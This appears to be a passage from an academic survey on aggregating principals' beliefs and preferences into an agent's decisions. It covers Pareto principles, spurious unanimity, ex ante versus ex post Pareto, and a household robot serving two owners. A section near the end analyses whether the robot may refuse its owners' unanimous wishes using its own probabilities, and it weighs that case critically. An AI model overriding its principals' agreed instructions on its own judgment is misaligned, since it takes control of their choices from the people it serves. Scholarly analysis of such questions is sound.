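Graded plausibility also weakens rationality by allowing intransitive preferences. Nakamura argues that an agent meant to reflect such beliefs may have to accept this. If the agent's preferences must be transitive, they are ordinary Bewley preferences, and every probability in its belief set must be among the most plausible for every principal who counts. The agent can therefore use the whole overlap between 0.4 and 0.6 only if Alice and Bob each find every probability in it at least as plausible as any other. If Alice finds 0.55 even slightly more plausible than every other probability, and Bob does the same for 0.45, the agent can't use any of the overlap.

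### Agreement in withholding judgment

The Pareto principle does not account for undecided principals. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study a counterpart called Pareto*, which says that if no principal considers f at least as good as g, the agent may not either. When everyone's preferences are complete, Pareto* is equivalent to weak Pareto, because a principal who doesn't consider f at least as good as g must prefer g. When principals can be undecided, Pareto* requires more than weak Pareto.

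Pareto* requires too much. Kurata and Nakamura proved that when the principals' utilities are independent, an agent that satisfies Pareto* must adopt one principal's values, unless the principals who count all have the same single probability function, and not just the same set of several.

In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform gives Ann 30 in one state and −70 in the other, and gives Bob the reverse. Both think the first state has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The reform is worth 10 to Ann at 0.8 and 10 to Bob at 0.2, so neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform under every probability. By Pareto*, the agent must not consider it at least as good either. Yet with equal weights the reform's average utility is −20 in both states, so the agent should clearly keep the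 status quo. Ann and Bob withhold their endorsement for opposite reasons, and Kurata and Nakamura conclude that such agreement should not bind the agent.

They therefore restrict Pareto* to common-taste acts. Suppose the reform gives both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, and that Ann's probability for the first state ranges from 0.6 to 0.8 while Bob's ranges from 0.2 to 0.3. The reform breaks even at 0.7, so neither can endorse it. The common-taste condition of Danan and colleagues would still allow the agent to use 0.8 alone, value the reform at 10 and adopt it. The restricted Pareto* rules this out. This restricted condition holds if and only if the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities and, for every choice of one probability function from each principal's set, the agent's set contains some weighted average of the chosen functions.

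This limits how small the agent's belief set can be. The robot's owners have ranges of 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6. Any number in the overlap can be picked from both ranges, and averaging it with itself gives the same number, so the agent must keep the whole overlap. If both owners count, the full Pareto principle also confines the agent's range to the overlap, so that range is exactly 0.4 to 0.6.

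The dictatorship result depends on uncertainty about states. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, apply Pareto* to lotteries with known probabilities and principals who are unsure of their own utilities. In that setting, an agent can satisfy Pareto* while giving weight to every principal.

### Complete preferences without a single probability

An agent that follows maxmin can rank all acts, but it can reject an act that all its principals prefer. Suppose Alice, Bob and the agent all follow maxmin with the same range for the probability of rain, 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent averages the two principals' utilities. Act f gives Alice 1 unit of utility if it rains and Bob 1 unit if it stays dry. Act g gives each of them 0.45 for certain. Each principal values f at its worst case, 0.4, so both prefer g. But f always gives exactly one of them a unit, so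 the agent values f at 0.5 and g at 0.45, and it chooses f.

Alice's worst case is dry weather and Bob's is rain, and the agent knows that these can't both happen. If the owners had Bewley preferences, both would be undecided between f and g, so they would have no shared preference for the agent to violate.

Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud proved a general version of this result in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty* (2007). In their framework, a maxmin principal who has a range of probabilities rather than a single one either dictates or gets zero weight, even if everyone has the same range. Zuber extended the impossibility to a wider class of preferences in *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle* (2015). He assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, satisfy independence when the probabilities are known, and rank an act at least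 as high as any other that it matches or beats in every state. If the principals' tastes are independent, strong Pareto then requires all of them to maximise expected utility with the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato independently reached a similar conclusion.

Chambers and Hayashi (2006), in *Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, argue that two axioms of Savage's theory, P3 and P4, are each incompatible with strong Pareto. P4 requires that the event someone would rather bet on not depend on the prize. With the original probabilities, an agent that follows its owners must bet on rain if the prize is live seedlings, since only Alice cares about those, and on dry weather if the prize is a clean car. P3 requires the ranking of two outcomes to be the same whichever event they occur in. An agent that adds up the owners' expected utilities violates P3 because the weight it gives each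 owner's utility changes with the weather.

Changing the form of the agent's preferences can still help if we also weaken the Pareto principle. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (Alon and Gayer, 2016) assumes an agent that follows maxmin and imposes two weaker Pareto conditions. The agent's utility is then a weighted average of the principals' utilities, and its belief set contains only weighted averages of their probabilities.

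### Choosing between options the agent cannot rank

An agent that cannot rank its options still has to choose one. In the example of the robot's free afternoon, the robot gives each owner a weight of 1 and uses a range of 0.1 to 0.9 for the probability of rain, which the common-taste condition allows. Planting the seedlings is then worth between 1 and 9 in total, washing the car between 2 and 18, and putting up the shelves 9. The robot prefers the shelves to the seedlings but cannot rank the shelves against the car.

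Danan and colleagues describe how it could decide. Any transitive way of completing the ranking, given a mild continuity condition, amounts to valuing each act f at

α(f)·(its lowest expected utility) + (1 − α(f))·(its highest expected utility),

where α(f) lies between 0 and 1 and measures caution. With α equal to 1 for every act, which is maxmin, the robot puts up the shelves, since it values the car at only 2. With α at 0.5 it values the car at 10 and washes it. Its owners would therefore have to agree on a degree of caution as well as on their weights.

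Choosing arbitrarily each time is worse. Suppose the robot is about to put up the shelves when it gets the chance to wash the car instead. It cannot rank the two, so it may switch. It then gets the chance to put up the shelves slightly crooked, worth 3.9 to Alice and 4.9 to Bob. It cannot rank this against washing the car either, so it may switch again. Whatever the weather, both owners are now worse off than with straight shelves, although neither switch went against the robot's preferences.

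A fixed, transitive completion prevents this. But if the robot completes its ranking by choosing one probability from its set, it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser again, and the other probabilities in the set don't affect what it does.

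## Spurious unanimity

Using a set of beliefs or an incomplete ranking does not help an agent obey the Pareto principle when its principals' beliefs differ greatly. The problem may be the principle itself. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argued that some unanimous preferences give an agent no reason to follow them. He wrote the article in 1997, and it influenced the debate for years before a journal published it.

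Mongin imagines a plan to build a bridge between two countries. L is poor, with a long tradition of handicrafts, simple farming and peaceful social life. T, across the river, has modernised fast at the expense of its traditions and environment. Some people in L expect the bridge to bring a flood of products, people and techniques from T, which will end a way of life they consider backward. The others think L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so they expect the bridge to make life slightly more convenient for the poor and leave intact a way of life they treasure. An international organisation will build the bridge as soon as the people of L agree, so none of them worry about the cost.

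Everyone in L wants the bridge. Mongin claims that their agreement carries no normative weight and that the organisation should not use it to justify the funding. He calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*, because the people share a preference but not the reasons for it. This can happen even when both groups are rational and have coherent beliefs and values.

### Two disagreements that cancel out

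Take an event E and two outcomes, c and c′. Principal 1 thinks E more likely than not and prefers c to c′. Principal 2 thinks E less likely than not and prefers c′ to c. Act a yields c if E occurs and c′ otherwise, while act b does the reverse. For each principal,

EUᵢ(a) − EUᵢ(b) = (2·pᵢ(E) − 1)·(uᵢ(c) − uᵢ(c′)).

Both factors are positive for principal 1 and negative for principal 2, so the product is positive for each and both prefer a. If one of them adopted the other's view of E, they would disagree about the acts. If they swapped views of E, both would prefer b.

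In the bridge example, E is the event that T's businesses move in. The alternative to the bridge is the status quo rather than a mirror image like b, but the two disagreements cancel in the same way.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give another example in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two men have agreed to fight a duel, but either can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal, so he should fight only if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. Each is at least 85% sure, so the duel is worth at least 0.85·1 − 0.15·5 = 0.1 to him. Both therefore prefer the duel, and the ex ante Pareto principle requires society to prefer it too. As Metschl notes, the men can't both be right about who will win, so one of them wants the duel because of a false belief.

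### Why opposed reasons give no verdict

Mongin's argument rests on three premises about the agent, whom he calls the observer.

1. The agent must have reasons for ranking the option that everyone prefers above the alternative.
2. The fact that people prefer an option is not in itself a reason.
3. The agent's reasons may come only from the principals' preferences and from the principals' reasons for them.

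Someone who defends the usual Pareto principle accepts the first premise, rejects the second, and lets the agent consider preferences alone.

Mongin supports the second premise by pointing out that a preference may express only a taste. If I would rather read a book than do gymnastics, it does not follow that I should skip the exercise, or that libraries should get more money. A preference can also conflict with the person's own welfare, as when a smoker prefers to carry on although stopping would be better for him. Mongin sees no reason why such preferences should become compelling when everyone shares them. The people of L may all have overlooked how the bridge will redirect trade.

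The third premise preserves the individualism of the Pareto principle by preventing the agent from bringing in values of its own.

If preferences are not reasons, the agent has to take its reasons from the principals' reasons. But one group in L wants the bridge because it expects the bridge to sweep away the old way of life, and the other wants it because it expects the old way of life to survive. The agent cannot accept both reasons, and the third premise provides no principle for choosing between them.

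The agent therefore has no verdict for or against the bridge. It may still decide in favour, but only by siding with one of the groups, and then the unanimity is not what justifies the decision. Gilboa and colleagues likewise do not argue that the duel should be stopped, only that society should not use the men's agreement to justify it.

A calculation shows what arbitration would involve. Suppose the agent gives the first man's utility a weight of w₁ and the second man's a weight of w₂, and gives the first man a probability p of winning. The duel is then worth

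w₁·(6p − 5) + w₂·(1 − 6p).

If p lies between one sixth and five sixths, both brackets are negative, and the agent rejects the duel whatever the weights. To favour the duel, the agent must be very confident that one man will win and must also give his utility far more weight. At p = 0.85, the first man's utility has to count more than 41 times as much as the second man's. Endorsing the duel therefore means taking one man's side, and even an agent that rejects it goes beyond the men's own reasons, because it has to choose a probability and weights for itself.

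### How common such cases are

Under Savage's axioms, two principals will agree spuriously on infinitely many pairs of acts if they have different probability functions and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders. This can happen even when their probabilities for an event are on the same side of one half. Suppose Alice gives rain a probability of 0.3 and Bob gives it 0.2. Let E be the event that it rains or a roulette wheel lands in a marked third. Alice's probability for E is 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 0.53, while Bob's is 0.2 + 0.8/3, or about 0.47. If Alice prefers c to c′ and Bob prefers c′ to c, both will prefer the act that gives c if E occurs and c′ otherwise to the act that gives the reverse. In Savage's framework, a suitable event replaces the wheel, as it did in the impossibility proof.

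Mongin suspects, but does not prove, that spurious unanimity also arises in theories other than expected utility, as long as they treat beliefs and desires as independent reasons for acting and cover enough acts. Alice and Bob's case is close to an example, since under maxmin they both preferred a sure payment, but out of opposite fears about the weather.

### A different route from the impossibility theorem

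Mongin's impossibility theorem already gives a reason to reject the Pareto principle, but only to those who insist that the agent be coherent. Even if individuals should follow expected utility theory, it would take a further argument to show that an agent acting for several of them should too.

The argument from spurious unanimity needs no such standard. It requires the agent to have reasons, but not to have a probability function or to maximise anything. But it is less precise, because no mathematical contradiction forces the conclusion and a critic can dispute what counts as a reason. Mongin suggests that some readers will want to keep both arguments, since each independently supports abandoning the principle.

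But the two arguments are connected. According to Mongin, the theorem's assumptions ensure that the Pareto principle applies to at least one case of genuine unanimity and at least one case of spurious unanimity, and the proof fails without the spurious cases.

If we discard as spurious only agreements like the duel, where beliefs and values are both opposed, we can still derive the impossibility. To avoid it, we must also discard agreements between people whose beliefs differ when only one of them has a stake, and Mongin's argument is less persuasive there. In the two-person proof, for example, Alice judges the planting by her beliefs about rain, while Bob has no stake in it. He has no reason that conflicts with hers, and the agent could adopt her view without overriding his interests.

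### What counts as the same reason

Mongin concedes that whether unanimity is spurious depends on how we describe people's reasons. Each duellist could say, "I will probably win, and I want to win," and under that description they have the same reason for fighting. Expected utility theory excludes this description because it uses one list of outcomes for everyone, so "the first man wins" is a single outcome that one man wants and the other dreads.

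Very fine descriptions cause the opposite problem. Suppose two gardeners both want to plant seedlings because they expect rain and want the plants to live. One gives rain a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.8. If sharing a reason meant having exactly the same probabilities and utilities, their agreement would be spurious, and so would nearly every agreement between real people. Mongin considers a restricted Pareto principle that avoids this problem by requiring only that people rank the relevant events and outcomes in the same order. The gardeners meet this requirement, but the duellists don't. He eventually rejects the principle for a different reason, which is that people can agree on a probability they would abandon if they pooled their private evidence.

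Sher (2020), in *How perspective-based aggregation undermines the Pareto principle*, would have the agent look beyond reasons to the broader perspectives behind people's preferences. But the more of their perspectives people must share for their agreement to count as genuine, the fewer unanimous preferences will qualify.

### Agreement without uncertainty

Mongin also applies his argument to cases without uncertainty. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end L's traditional way of life and make life more convenient for the poor. The "cynics" welcome the end of tradition but would rather the poor stayed as they are, because they fear that people who become better off will demand more say in politics. The "sentimentalists" want to help the poor but would like to keep the traditions. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the effect it dislikes,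 so both support the bridge. Mongin denies that the agent has to endorse this shared preference. Metschl cites a similar example from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which a Catholic and a communist agree that a national health insurance plan that prohibits abortion is better than no plan.

This extension may prove too much, because ordinary trade has the same structure. Suppose Alice swaps her bicycle for Bob's guitar. She is glad to get the guitar and sorry to lose the bicycle, and he feels the reverse. If agreement for opposed reasons carries no weight even under certainty, the fact that both want the swap gives no one a reason to favour it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, observe that people commonly approve of trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs may show that at least one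 party is mistaken.

Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from the principle that an agent should choose whatever gives everyone more welfare, and he thinks the second deserves serious consideration. He could use it to justify the swap. But it could also justify the bridge, if the bridge leaves each cynic and each sentimentalist better off on balance. To treat the cases differently, Mongin would have to say that the people of L are judging what their country should be like, while Alice and Bob are concerned with their own lives.

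Accepting the extension would also be a problem for anyone who relies on Harsanyi's theorem, which applies the Pareto principle to lotteries with known probabilities, whatever people's reasons for their preferences. The argument is easier to defend if it is limited to conflicting beliefs, because one of the duellists will get an outcome he would have refused had he known it was coming, while the cynics and sentimentalists will all get what they expected.

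### Whether consent is enough

The people of L might reply that they have agreed to the bridge and that their reasons are their own business. Metschl raises the possibility that principals may insist on their unanimous choice even when they know it results from radically different beliefs and values.

Mongin responds by separating what people prefer from what they decide. Voters may elect a president unanimously even though some of them voted strategically for a candidate they did not prefer. The result is legitimate because the voters chose it, but the Pareto principle does not apply because their preferences were not unanimous. Similarly, a unanimous vote for the bridge could make building it legitimate. Mongin thinks spurious unanimity probably creates some difficulty for democratic decisions, but not enough to call democratic sovereignty into question. He is arguing against the claim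 that a shared preference is binding before anyone has made a decision.

Broome's *Weighing goods* (1991) makes a similar distinction and rejects the Pareto principle outright as "an ill-begotten hybrid". In his view, we can connect people's preferences with what should come about, as democracy does, or connect each person's good with the general good. The Pareto principle mixes the two by connecting people's preferences with the general good.

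If Alice and Bob jointly tell their robot to wash the car, they may reasonably expect it to obey without examining their motives. But the Pareto principle applies to every pair of acts, including acts that neither owner has considered, and the impossibility proofs use this. A robot could therefore follow its owners' joint instructions and rely on its own ranking for everything else. It would sometimes carry out an instruction that it ranked below the alternative, so its behaviour as a whole would not fit a single set of beliefs and values, but its owners might mind that less than being overruled.

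### Judges, investors and trustees

How much consent should count may depend on who bears the consequences. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, reaches this view by studying groups that must give reasons for their decisions. In one such group, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused harm through that negligence.

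| Judge | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the legal rule |

Every judge would deny damages, but the panel awards them if it settles each of the three questions by majority vote and then applies the law. The panel could avoid this conflict by requiring more than a two-thirds majority on each question, but more complicated decisions do not always allow such a remedy. Nehring considers decisions that depend on at least five questions, where no single answer settles the matter either way. He proves that any method of settling the questions separately, other than letting one person dictate, will sometimes overturn a unanimous conclusion.

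In Mongin's main examples, people disagree about both facts and values. Nehring shows that a disagreement about facts alone can be enough to make unanimity spurious. Two investors would share the profits of a project equally. The project returns ten times the outlay if two independent events both occur, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth backing only if its chance of success is above 10%. One investor gives the first event a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the other reverses these numbers. Each puts the chance of success at 9% and would decline. But if they average their probabilities for each event separately, they get 0.5 for each event and a 25% chance of success, so they would invest.

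They could avoid this by linearly averaging their probabilities for the project's success directly, which gives 9%. But the pair could not then derive that 9% from their probabilities for the two events, and Nehring thinks this would seriously weaken their claim to have based the decision on reasons.

Nehring assumes that each member of the pair already knows the other's opinions, so neither has anything left to learn. If the money is their own, he sees a strong case for respecting their agreement to invest. Overruling them would be paternalistic because it would replace both people's considered beliefs with a belief that neither holds. A pluralist would add that two people can disagree without either being irrational, and a liberal would add that people have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs.

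Now suppose the two are trustees investing for a child who has inherited the money. They have no legitimate stake, so their preferences don't count and their opinions matter only as evidence. Nehring argues that the relevant evidence is what each thinks about each event, and that their shared conclusion adds nothing to it. The pair may therefore be right to invest even though both would decline. He admits that this is odd, because either trustee acting alone would be right to decline on the same information.

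By this test, the insurer who consults a panel of experts need not follow their unanimous advice, because the experts are in the same position as the trustees. The people of L are closer to the investors, because they will live with the bridge. Mongin may be right that their agreement gives the organisation no reason to think the bridge is good, but the organisation would still need a justification for overruling them.

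## Ex ante and ex post Pareto

*Ex ante* Pareto requires the agent to prefer one act to another whenever every principal does by his own beliefs, even if their agreement is spurious. *Ex post* Pareto avoids this problem by applying only to outcomes. Economists call it *ex post* because it compares outcomes as if everyone already knew which state was true. For outcomes x and y, it requires the agent to prefer x to y if uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for every principal i.

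Ex post Pareto does not rank acts whose outcomes depend on the state, so the agent needs another rule to rank them. Mongin and Pivato therefore describe an ex post *criterion*, which combines ex post Pareto with a decision theory for the agent. One undemanding rule is *dominance*, under which the agent prefers act f to act g if it prefers f's outcome to g's in every state.

Suppose the robot could carry out a project that helps one of its owners and harms the other, depending on the weather. Alice still gives rain a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. Without the project, both get 0.

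| | Utility if it rains | Utility if it stays dry | Expected utility by own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | +10 | −15 | +7.5 |
| Bob | −15 | +10 | +7.5 |
| Sum | −5 | −5 | |

Both owners want the project, so ex ante Pareto requires the robot to carry it out. But their utilities add up to −5 whether or not it rains. A robot that adds them with equal weights therefore rejects the project, whatever probability it assigns to rain. It also rejects the project with unequal weights if the larger weight is less than 1.5 times the smaller.

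Ex post Pareto by itself does not forbid the project, because one owner gains and the other loses whatever the weather. The robot's weights, together with dominance, lead it to reject the project.

If Alice and Bob shared a probability p of rain, they could not both want the project. Alice would expect 25p − 15 and Bob would expect 10 − 25p, which add up to −5, so at least one of them would expect to lose. Mongin and Pivato explain that an agent can accept both criteria under risk, but not under uncertainty.

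### An agent with its own probability

Economists encountered this conflict well before Mongin proved his theorem. Jacques Drèze distinguished the two standards in 1965, in a paper on how markets allocate goods under uncertainty, and Ross Starr developed the distinction in 1973. Starr and later Hammond (1981), in *Ex-ante and ex-post welfare optimality under uncertainty*, considered only the two extreme solutions of accepting one standard or the other. The choice affects how we judge financial markets, where traders often disagree about the future. Baccelli and Pivato point out that Mongin's theorem casts doubt on the routine use of ex ante Pareto to assess such institutions.

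In the ex post position, the agent uses its principals' utilities but its own probabilities. Mongin reports that most writers on the impossibility theorem would keep the agent rational and give up the ex ante principle.

Unanimity about outcomes limits the agent's utility function without fully determining it. Any function that rises when everyone's utility rises satisfies ex post Pareto, including one that values each outcome at the lower of the two principals' utilities. If the agent also respects unanimity about lotteries with known chances, Harsanyi's theorem implies that its utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, and the principals only need to agree on the weights.

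The ex post position doesn't specify which probability the agent should use, and the agent's choice often depends on that probability. On the robot's free afternoon, with a weight of 1 on each owner and a probability p₀ of rain, planting the seedlings is worth 10p₀, washing the car is worth 20(1 − p₀), and putting up the shelves is worth 9. The robot washes the car if p₀ is below 0.55, plants the seedlings if it is above 0.9, and otherwise puts up the shelves. It could take p₀ from Alice, from Bob, from some average of the two or from a weather service. It could also make its own forecast of, say, 0.95, which is higher than either owner's.

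### The argument from full information

The main argument for the ex post position is based on what the agent would choose if it knew everything. The argument goes back to *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2010), and *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) develops it with an example about two children, Adam and Bill.

Two children will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them, and she can make only one of two medicines. The first will leave both children with a considerable visual impairment, which has a utility of 0.8. The second will give one child perfect sight, which has a utility of 1, and leave the other with a severe impairment, which has a utility of 0.65. Each child is equally likely to get perfect sight, so the second medicine has an expected utility of 0.825 for each. Ex ante Pareto favours the second medicine because this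 is higher than the 0.8 each child would get from the first.

Teresa, however, gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. If she knew which of Adam and Bill would be the unlucky one, she would choose the first medicine for his sake, so she can work out in advance that she would choose it whatever she learned. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. Their principle is that if someone would rightly rank two options the same way in every state that has a positive probability, they should rank them that way before they know the state.

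Teresa might reply that a guardian who cared only about Adam would want the second medicine, and so would one who cared only about Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardians agree only because they don't know how things will turn out. If they knew, one of them would object.

Likewise, if Alice and Bob knew tomorrow's weather, one of them would oppose the project. A robot with equal weights would reject it whether or not it rains, so it can reject the project by dominance, without assigning a probability to rain.

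The argument does not settle every disagreement. A second project gives Alice +20 if it rains and −20 if it stays dry, and gives Bob −10 if it rains and +15 if it stays dry. By their own beliefs, Alice expects +16 and Bob expects +12.5, so both want it. The total is +10 if it rains and −5 if it stays dry, so the robot would accept the project if it knew it would rain and refuse if it knew it would stay dry. Since it doesn't know, it has to use its own probability, and will accept the project only if it gives rain more than one chance in three. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve acknowledge a similar limit. Their principle would not apply if only Adam needed treatment, because Teresa's choice between the medicines would then depend on the state.

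Even for the first project, the argument assumes that Alice and Bob have the same weights in both states. If the robot instead adds up its owners' own expected utilities, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1 in rain and the reverse in dry weather, so in either weather it values the first project at 0.9·10 − 0.1·15 = 7.5. This robot would also make the same choice whatever it learned about the weather, but it would choose the project. Anyone who rejects the project therefore has to explain why an owner's weight should not depend on the state. In Teresa's case, the reason is that her duty to whoever is worse off is the same in both states.

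Teresa's case also shows that the two principles can conflict when everyone shares the same probabilities, if the agent cares about equality. *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015) describes a literature divided between two responses. Peter Diamond cared about equality of expected utility and relaxed the rationality requirements, while Hammond and Broome kept those requirements and gave up ex ante Pareto. On Diamond's approach, an agent with one indivisible prize may prefer to toss a coin for it. Critics objected that once the coin has landed, the agent should want to toss it again to restore equal chances. Fleurbaey notes that Epstein and Segal reply by letting the agent compute expected utilities at one relevant time only, so that one toss is enough. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can include fairness in the description of an outcome, since losing after a fair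 chance may be less unfair than losing without one. If that difference matters enough, Teresa may choose the second medicine without violating their principle.

### When outcomes are themselves uncertain

The statement that Alice gains 10 if it rains may summarise further uncertainty. For example, her gain might also depend on whether there is a frost next week. Hild, Jeffrey and Risse (2003), in *Flipping and ex post aggregation*, showed that adding this kind of detail can reverse a group's choice under ex post aggregation, even though each member's preferences between the acts stay the same. The choice may keep "flipping" as the group adds more detail to its model.

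To illustrate this with the first project, suppose Alice gives frost a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, and neither thinks frost depends on tomorrow's rain. The project's full results are as follows.

| State | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, frost | +9 | −6 | +3 |
| Rain, no frost | +19 | −16 | +3 |
| Dry, frost | −16 | +19 | +3 |
| Dry, no frost | −6 | +9 | +3 |

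If it rains, Alice expects 0.9·9 + 0.1·19 = 10 and Bob expects 0.1·(−6) + 0.9·(−16) = −15, as before. Their expectations for dry weather are also unchanged, so each owner still expects 7.5 from the project. But the owners' total is now +3 in every state, so a robot that weights them equally will carry out the project whatever probabilities it gives to rain and frost.

The robot would also have accepted the project under a very rough description that treated it as a single outcome worth 7.5 to each owner. Adding the weather to the description made the robot refuse, and adding the frost makes it accept again. A third event that Alice and Bob disagree about could turn the total negative once more. Ex ante Pareto favours the project at every level of detail, because both owners always want it.

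This is also a problem for the argument from full information when beliefs differ. The robot refused the project because it thought it would refuse whatever it learned, but that was true only of what it could learn about rain.

In *The Instability of Robust Aggregation*, Hild looked for rules that avoid such reversals. He wanted a group's choice between roughly described options to stay the same when its members use a more detailed model. He found that any rule he calls robust can meet this condition only if it reduces to ex ante aggregation.

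A defender of the ex post position can reply that an outcome is supposed to include everything the principals care about. On this view, only the most detailed description leads to the right verdict, and the reversals come from describing outcomes in too little detail. That may be correct in theory, but no real agent can describe outcomes so completely.

In practice, the robot may not need to model every event. If Alice, Bob and the robot all gave frost the same probability in each kind of weather, adding frost to the robot's model would not change the expected total. The robot therefore only needs to include events that affect its owners and that they disagree about, though it may have trouble knowing when it has found them all.

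### Different names for the same people

Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, raised a different problem for ex ante Pareto, arguing that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person.

Her later paper *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* gives the example of a doctor who has one dose of a medicine and two patients, Belinda and another Alice. The doctor knows that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones will come later, but not which of them is Alice. The doctor can give Ms Smith the whole dose, which is worth 10 to Ms Smith and 0 to Ms Jones, or split it, which is worth 4 to each.

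| | Whole dose to the first arrival | Split dose |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 4 |
| Belinda | 5 | 4 |
| Ms Smith | 10 | 4 |
| Ms Jones | 0 | 4 |

By the doctor's probabilities, Alice and Belinda both have better prospects if the doctor gives the whole dose to the first arrival. Ms Jones has worse prospects under this policy, although she is either Alice or Belinda. Ex ante Pareto therefore ranks the first policy higher under one pair of names and does not rank the two policies under the other. Ex post Pareto does not have this problem, because Alice ends up with the same welfare whatever we call her.

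The difficulty extends beyond people with two surnames. If a coin has landed out of sight, we can refer to "whoever is Alice if it landed heads and Belinda if it landed tails". Mahtani argues that such descriptions are available in almost every choice involving uncertainty and more than one person.

Mahtani considers two ways to repair the ex ante Pareto principle. The first counts a policy as better if it is better for everyone under at least one set of descriptions. This is almost the same as maximising total expected welfare, because we can nearly always construct descriptions under which everyone has an equal share of the total. Mahtani prefers the second repair, which requires a policy to be better under every set of descriptions, but this makes the principle much weaker. Suppose Neil has a welfare of 15 whatever happens, and Martha can have either 4 for certain or an even chance of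 9 or 0. The gamble is better for Martha and makes no difference to Neil, yet the repaired principle does not count it as better, because some gerrymandered description picks out a person whose prospects get worse.

Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that this repair would also prevent the principle from supporting fair lotteries. If half a dose is almost useless, both patients would rather toss a coin for the whole dose. But once we call the winner Ms Lucky and the loser Ms Unlucky, the coin toss is worse for Ms Unlucky than splitting the dose. Bovens does not think adding two names should make this difference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle*, propose another solution and argue that the puzzle would have only a limited effect on welfare economics and ethics even if unsolved.

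Mahtani calculates everyone's prospects from the decision-maker's probabilities, so her puzzle matters most for an agent that works out what would be good for people without consulting them. It seems less serious when Alice and Bob each tell the robot which act they prefer.

### Overruling the principals

If Alice and Bob both ask for the first project, a robot that refuses may seem paternalistic. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve consider a similar objection by imagining that Adam and Bill are rational adults who know as much as Teresa and both want the gamble. They give two reasons to doubt that respect for autonomy requires her to agree. First, the men's preferences rest on incomplete information, and following such preferences may not promote their autonomy. Second, autonomy may only require respecting people's wishes about choices that are theirs to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa.

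Neither reason does much to justify the robot in setting aside Alice and Bob's wishes. They own it, so they can claim a right to decide what it does. And if incomplete information were enough reason to set aside someone's wishes, few requests about the future would have to be respected.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make an exception that is closer to the robot's situation. If Adam and Bill had each charged Teresa with pursuing his expected interests, she might well have good reason to do what both preferred. They apply the same idea to a 2009 decision by a US task force, which recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. The task force judged that the expected costs to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits, although screening would have helped some of those who would otherwise be worst off. A doctor acting for a particular patient should not advise her to do something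 she can expect to be bad for her. But public officials also have a duty of distributive justice, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think can justify departing from ex ante Pareto when allocating medical resources.

By this standard, the case for the ex post position is stronger for a government than for a household robot. The robot's owners could still give it a duty to prevent either of them from gaining when the other would lose too much, but they would have to agree to that in advance.

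The principals may also distrust the agent's probability. Suppose the robot gives rain a probability of 0.2 and therefore refuses the second project, which it values at −2. Alice thinks this probability is much too low, and Bob thinks it is too high. By their own beliefs, the refusal deprives Alice of an expected gain of 16 and Bob of 12.5. If they trusted the robot's forecast enough to adopt it, Alice would expect to lose 12 from the project and would stop wanting it. So whenever the robot refuses something that both owners still want after hearing its forecast, at least one of them has not accepted that forecast.

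A good forecasting record might win them over. Without one, both have a reason to use a different machine.

Ex post Pareto permits the agent to overrule its principals even when they fully agree. Suppose both owners want live seedlings and give rain a probability of 0.9. They have the same beliefs and the same values, so their agreement is not spurious. But the robot may use a probability of 0.1 and decide that the seedlings are not worth planting.

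## Unanimity restricted to shared beliefs

An agent that obeys only ex post Pareto can ignore a probability that all its principals share. Gilboa and colleagues rule this out with a condition between the ex ante and ex post principles. Unanimity then binds the agent only when the principals compare acts that depend on events to which they all assign the same probability, so agreements like the duel are not binding.

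An event is *agreed* if every principal gives it the same probability. An act is a *shared lottery* if the principals agree on the probability of each possible result. The *restricted Pareto condition* requires the agent to be indifferent between two shared lotteries whenever every principal is.

Suppose both owners give rain a probability of 0.9. Planting Alice's seedlings is then a shared lottery, so the comparison with a roulette wheel from the two-person proof still works. A robot that cares about the seedlings must therefore also give rain a probability of 0.9. If Bob gives rain a probability of 0.1, planting is no longer a shared lottery and the condition does not apply, which blocks the impossibility proof.

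### Why the agent's beliefs become an average

Gilboa and colleagues assume that the principals and the agent all maximise subjective expected utility and that everyone can divide events without limit. They prove that restricted Pareto holds if and only if

- the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, up to a constant, and
- for every event E, p₀(E) = v₁·p₁(E) + … + vₙ·pₙ(E), where the weights v₁, …, vₙ add up to 1 and are the same for every event.

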